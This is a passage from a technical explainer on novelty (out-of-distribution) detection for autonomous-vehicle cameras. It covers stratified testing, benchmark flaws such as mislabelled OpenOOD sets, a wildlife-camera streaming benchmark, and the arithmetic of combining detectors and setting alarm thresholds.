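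Memory could have helped with the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could treat an object that has left one sensor's field of view as probably still present. The planner would then still have had a reason to brake when the deer left the radar's field of view.

Poor calibration could cause the geometric test to detect an obstacle correctly but put it in the wrong place. With the stereo camera described above, turning one camera inwards or outwards by a tenth of a degree shifts every disparity by four pixels. An obstacle 50 m away would then appear to be 35 m or 86 m away. The obstacle might still look upright, so the test could still detect it.

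A comparison with lidar would expose this error, but the camera and lidar can also be misaligned. A misalignment of 1.5 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 95 m away by 2.5 m sideways, enough to fail the position test. If all distant objects are displaced in the same direction, a sensor has probably moved. If only one object fails the test, the cause is more likely to be that object or the way one detector handles it.

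Some novel objects break no geometric rule. A horse, for example, stands above the road surface, moves smoothly and appears at the same position to every sensor. The comparison of classes is the only test it might fail, and only if the camera and lidar software give it different wrong labels. Geometric measurements can still give the planner the object's rough size, position and speed, which may be enough to avoid hitting it, but they don't show that the animal may bolt when a car passes close by.

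## Testing and combining detectors

The horse passes nearly every geometric check, while the mattress that the classifier labels a car with 99% confidence may immediately fail one. A single error rate averages over such differences. To find out whether a detector is good enough for the road camera, developers need to test it separately on each kind of input the camera will record.

### Testing each kind of input separately

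A useful test set is divided into groups, or strata, each with its own error rate. The table gives invented results for the road camera at the threshold it will use in operation, which flags 5% of ordinary familiar objects.

| Stratum | Objects | Flagged | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear view | 1,000 | 50 | 5% false novelty |
| Familiar, in fog or at night | 200 | 60 | 30% false novelty |
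| Familiar, half hidden | 200 | 50 | 25% false novelty |
| Novel and distant (mattresses, suitcases) | 200 | 180 | 10% missed novelty |
| Novel but close (horses, motor scooters) | 200 | 60 | 70% missed novelty |
| Familiar parts rearranged | 200 | 40 | 80% missed novelty |

Across the three novel strata, the detector misses 53% of the objects. If the team had photographed 500 distant objects and only 50 from each of the other two strata, the same detector would have missed 21%. The overall figure depends on which objects were easiest to collect, so only the separate rows are worth comparing.

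The threshold must also stay the same in every row. Choosing a new one for the foggy objects would bring the reported false novelty rate back to 5%, but a camera with one threshold would still flag 30% of them as novel.

Published results vary just as much between strata. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on CLIP. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, the detector accepted 18.2% of Textures images as familiar but 60.9% of NINCO images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it accepted almost no handwritten digits but 37.3% of CIFAR-100 images, which show ordinary objects and animals.

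Tests can easily miss two other kinds of failure. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a widely used benchmark for object detectors scores only the objects that the software detects. If the software overlooks a mattress, the benchmark records no error, so the team should also report how many novel objects the software never detected. *In or Out?* adds synthetic images that test for particular weaknesses, some of which could matter if a camera fails. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy images, particularly those that work well on natural images.

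### OpenOOD and newer benchmarks

OpenOOD is a set of benchmarks and software for running many detectors under the same conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* divides novel images into "near" and "far" groups, which correspond to close and distant novelty. For ImageNet-1K, the near group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 classes, and NINCO. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

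Progress has been mainly on the far group. On a ResNet-50, a newer score called ASH raised AUROC from MSP's 0.852 to 0.957 on the far group, but only from 0.760 to 0.782 on the near group. However, OpenOOD's developers sorted the ImageNet test sets into these groups by how well existing detectors performed on them, so the near group is harder for those detectors partly because of how it was chosen.

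A "full-spectrum" version also counts corrupted pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of known classes as familiar. On the near group, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 0.10. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. But it started below MSP, so its small drop alone does not make it a good detector.

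OpenOOD was still in wide use in 2026. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) used it to compare four ways of training a classifier. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) took the results of rival methods from earlier papers and OpenOOD's public leaderboard. Reusing published results saves a lot of computing, but the ranking may not hold for a different network.

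Other benchmarks apply the same strata to specialised images. *OpenMIBOOD* treats one group of tissue images as familiar, two related groups as familiar under changed conditions, and six more as close novelty. Its distant novelty includes 29,675 image crops from slides with a different stain. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tests detectors on OpenOOD, OpenMIBOOD and a third benchmark, ICONIC-444, and adds a stratum of "extreme" novelty. Its researchers retuned the methods for each benchmark because most were developed on CIFAR and ImageNet. The road camera's developers should expect to retune theirs too.

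OpenOOD has no stratum for half-hidden objects or rearranged parts, so the developers would have to photograph these themselves.

### Errors in the test set

Test sets often contain familiar things labelled as novel, including sets other than Places and Textures. *In or Out?* examined 400 images from each of several sets that others had used as novel for ImageNet-1K. Excluding unclear cases, 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard contained objects from ImageNet-1K's classes, compared with only 2.5% of those from iNaturalist.

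These mistakes make good detectors look worse than they are. Suppose the mislabelled images in SSB-hard score like other familiar images. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would then accept about 40% of SSB-hard, and its AUROC would be 0.79. SSB-hard is one of the two sets in OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet, so mislabelling may explain part of the slow progress on that group.

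They also penalise better networks more. In one picture of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and accepted the picture. The test counted this as a missed novelty. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole and flagged the picture, which the test counted as correct. When the researchers removed such images from a set of wildlife photographs, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis.

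Test sets for object detection can also contain known objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, examined a widely used set of 1,852 "novel" images. Only 5.6% of the images contained known objects, but those objects made up about 13% of all detections. Their presence raised FPR95 by 5.6 points for a system trained on driving scenes and by 9.9 points for one trained on everyday photographs.

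Wu and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, in which supposedly familiar data contain unlabelled novel objects. They estimate that 16.5% of the images in the driving dataset's test set contain at least one. If the road camera's held-out recordings include a few horses, correctly flagging a horse counts as a false alarm. The developers then lower the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, and the camera accepts more novel objects.

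Researchers disagree about how to remove images of familiar objects from a novelty test set. *In or Out?* argues that software cannot do it, because a program that could reliably find familiar objects in difficult images would already have solved the problem the test poses. The NINCO researchers checked all 5,879 of their images by hand. Wu and colleagues instead discard any image in which a separate object detector finds a familiar class, with an optional human check.

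The manual method seems safer for close novelty. If the separate detector mistakes a horse for a cyclist, it discards the kind of image the test needs. The manual work is also manageable, as selecting and reviewing the classes for *ImageNet-OOD* took 26 hours.

### Tuning and pretraining on the answers

Tuning a detector on the novel images used to test it makes it look better than it is. Several early papers did this, according to *OpenOOD v1.5*. In OpenOOD's first version, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the novel test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 uses separate classes for training, tuning and testing.

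Using separate classes for the training outliers and the test outliers may not be enough for a fair test if the images are otherwise similar. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had a near-group AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.811 for maximum logit. OpenOOD attributes this success to training outliers that resemble one of the near test sets. On the far group, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.814, lower than the 0.824 for nearest neighbours, which used no training outliers.

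Pretraining can unintentionally have the same effect, as with the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. *OpenOOD v1.5* makes an exception for CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from far more than the familiar images. Developers should report results for such networks separately and include in their tests some objects newer than the pretraining data, such as a recently launched delivery robot.

### Novelty in a stream of photographs

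Most benchmarks use a fixed set of images and test only how a system ranks them. Novel-SS, which Tematelewo describes in the same thesis as the rain gauges, also tests what the system does next. It contains 163,560 photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in Serengeti National Park, Tanzania. Each training image shows one of ten known species, such as zebras or giraffes, standing or moving in daylight.

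The test has nine trials. Eight introduce one novelty each: new species, a new combination of known species, new activities (eating and resting), a new combination of known activities, dawn or dusk, night, snow, or fog. The ninth introduces nothing new. In each trial, the system receives 500 familiar images and then 1,500 that may include novel ones, in batches of ten. It can request labels for up to half of each batch and is tested on 1,000 images at the end.

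The baseline system computes several novelty signals and feeds them to a small classifier, which predicts the type of novelty. For new species and activities, the system averages the maximum logits of all the animals in the picture. For new combinations, it averages each class's logits over the animals and takes the highest average, which is lower when the animals belong to different classes. For new environments, it estimates how common the picture's low-level features are.

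The system decides when to start requesting labels by comparing the novelty scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300. The table shows the results. F1 combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. It is averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The classes are activities in the two activity trials and species in the others.

| Novelty | AUROC for novel images | Labels requested | F1 on novel images, no novelty handling | F1 on novel images, baseline |
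|---|---|---|---|---|
| New species | 0.83 | 720 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| New combination of species | 0.96 | 735 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| New activities | 0.71 | 735 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| New combination of activities | 0.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.84 | 735 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Night | 1.00 | 740 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Snow | 0.74 | 735 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 745 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The system detected new species fairly well but learned them poorly. After 720 labels, F1 was still only 0.07. Tematelewo attributes this to a total failure to recognise the rare new species. Giving rare classes more weight in training did not fix it. The system chose images by how novel they looked, which did not ensure that it collected enough examples of each rare animal.

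The system succeeded most clearly on new combinations of species, where its average error in counting animals also fell from 7.64 to 2.45. It never raised an alarm for new combinations of activities. The AUROC of 0.00 would mean that the system rated every novel image as more familiar than every image that was actually familiar, so the figure may only reflect the missing alarm. In a separate run where it was given perfect detection, the system reached an F1 of 0.74.

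In the trial with nothing new, the system raised a false alarm and requested 570 labels. Tematelewo had set the alarm to go off falsely in 10% of such trials, so a single false alarm is weak evidence about the true false-alarm rate. The tuning data also included three of the four new environments, all except night. The system still barely detected fog, which was in the tuning data, but it detected night perfectly.

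### Combining a score with a structural check

Suppose the road camera has a similarity score that misses 60% of novel objects and a structural check that misses 40%, and each wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects. If their errors are independent, a system that flags an object when either detector does will miss 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of novel objects. It will also wrongly flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of familiar objects, because it accepts an object only when both detectors accept it. Requiring both detectors to flag an object reduces wrongly flagged familiar objects to 0.05², or 0.25%, but misses 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, of novel ones.

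These rules are hard to compare because their false alarm rates differ. The last two rows of the table fix false novelty at 5%, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Rule | False novelty | Missed novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score alone | 5% | 60% |
| Structural check alone | 5% | 40% |
| Flag if either fires | 9.75% | 24% |
| Flag only if both fire | 0.25% | 76% |
| Flag if either fires, with both thresholds lowered | 5% | 37% |
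| Add the two scores and use one threshold | 5% | 25% |

At the same false alarm rate, flagging an input when either detector fires is only slightly better than using the structural check alone. Adding the detectors' scores is much better, because two mildly suspicious scores can together justify a flag.

Adding the scores works worse than using separate alarms when only one check can detect the novelty. Suppose home-built vehicles get similarity scores like those of familiar objects but average three standard deviations lower on the structural check. Adding the scores would miss 32% of these vehicles, while flagging an object when either check fires, with the lowered thresholds, would miss 14%. Developers who want the structural check mainly for compositional novelty should therefore let it raise an alarm by itself.

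All these figures assume that the two checks make independent errors, which is doubtful when both use the same image encoder (the network that turns pictures into features). If the encoder gives a horse nearly the same features as a cyclist, the similarity check accepts the horse, and a wheel check based on those features may also detect wheels that aren't there. Li and colleagues make the same point about logits and distances.

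If the correlation between the two checks' misses is ρ, the share of novel objects that both miss is

0.24 × (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, both checks miss the same 36% of novel inputs, instead of 24%. The highest possible ρ here is 2/3, at which both miss the same 40%, so the similarity score catches nothing that the structural check misses. Correlation also reduces the benefit of adding the scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within both the familiar and the novel group, the sum misses 40%, the same as the structural check alone.

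*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes the loss to greater variation in the totals. When the scores rise and fall together, the totals for familiar objects vary more, so the threshold must be lower to accept 95% of them. The totals for novel objects usually vary more too, so more of them exceed the threshold.

Developers can measure how often two checks miss the same objects. Suppose the score misses 120 of 200 novel objects and the structural check misses 80. If their errors are independent, both should miss about 48 of the same objects, so the structural check would catch 72 of the score's misses. If both miss 75, it catches only 45. Developers should count shared misses separately for each stratum, since two checks may fail together on horses but not on mattresses.

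Wu and colleagues tested a combination of two methods. They retrained an object detector to treat about 2,000 pictures of things resembling its known classes as background, and also tried filtering its detections with a nearest-neighbour score. The table counts detections in images without known objects, so the ideal count is zero.

| Training data and test images | Original | Filter only | Retraining only | Both |
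|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes, close novelty | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Driving scenes, distant novelty | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Everyday photographs, close novelty | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Everyday photographs, distant novelty | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

The filter let through 40% to 56% of the original detections and 41% to 60% of those left after retraining. Because it was nearly as useful after retraining, the two methods seem to catch largely different errors. However, retraining teaches the software to ignore novel objects, not to flag them. The planner would no longer receive a horse labelled "cyclist", but it might receive no object at all. A road vehicle would need a depth measurement to detect that something is there.

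### Saving time without missing confident errors

Running structural checks only on objects with low similarity scores can save time, but it skips the novel objects that most need checking, which are those that resemble known objects. In the example, the similarity score accepts 60% of novel objects, so these would never reach the structural check. The system would flag an object only if both checks flagged it, and would miss 76% of novel objects.

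A more generous limit helps only partly. Suppose the software runs the structural check on every object whose score falls in the range of the lowest-scoring 20% of familiar objects. With the same normal curves, 29% of novel objects still score too high to be checked, so the system would miss them even if the structural check were perfect. Overall, the system misses 57% of novel objects, compared with 40% if the structural check examined every object.

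The software can save a little time by skipping the structural check on objects that the score has already flagged, but 95% of familiar objects would still need it.

A better way to save time is to choose which objects to check by a criterion other than confidence, such as location. The software could check every object in the vehicle's planned path and skip those behind a barrier. It could also use a faster check on every object, or run the slow one on recordings after the drive. Checking recordings cannot prevent a collision during that drive, but if it covers a random sample of accepted objects, it can reveal confident errors that would otherwise go unreported.

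### What to do after a flag

When the detector flags an object, the planner should drop the label but keep the object's position, size and speed. The vehicle can then slow down and leave more room while the camera captures more frames. If those frames show a cyclist emerging from behind a van, the vehicle can continue normally. If the object remains unknown, the vehicle should treat it as something that might move unpredictably, and stop if it can't pass safely.

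When there is time, the system can have a person label the input. Images from a wildlife camera can wait days for a label, but people can label a moving car's recordings only after the drive.

The labels should come from flagged objects, a random sample of accepted ones, and kinds of object with few examples so far. Labeling only flagged objects cannot reveal the novel ones the detector missed, and Novel-SS shows that choosing the most novel-looking images may not help a system learn rare classes. The random sample needs to be large. If 1% of objects are novel and the detector misses 60% of them, checking 300 accepted objects would find only about two novel ones.

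The system can also use a few labels to test an alarm before acting on it, as Tematelewo suggests. If half of the incoming images were novel, five randomly chosen ones would all be familiar only 3% of the time. If a tenth were novel, this would happen 59% of the time, and the system would need 29 familiar labels in a row to rule out that rate with similar confidence.

To know when to reset the threshold, developers need to record every object's score, the threshold, the predicted class, the camera, the weather, the software version and which check raised the flag. They should count each object once, not once per frame. With a 5% false alarm rate, a day with 1,000 familiar objects should produce between about 36 and 64 flags on 95% of such days. If a day produces 90, something has probably changed.

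Developers can then use the labels to decide what to change. If most of the extra flags are on familiar objects with correct labels, the threshold is too high for the new conditions, and developers should reset it using held-out data that include those conditions. If the extra flags are on horses, the threshold is working as intended, and developers should collect pictures of horses for training. If the random sample contains more novel objects than before but the number of flags hasn't changed, the detector may be missing a new kind of object, and raising the threshold may help only if developers accept many false alarms.

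Any change to the network also requires a new threshold, even if the flag rate looks normal, because retraining changes the features used to compute the scores. In Novel-SS, the baseline system has to retrain its novelty classifier each time it updates the network.
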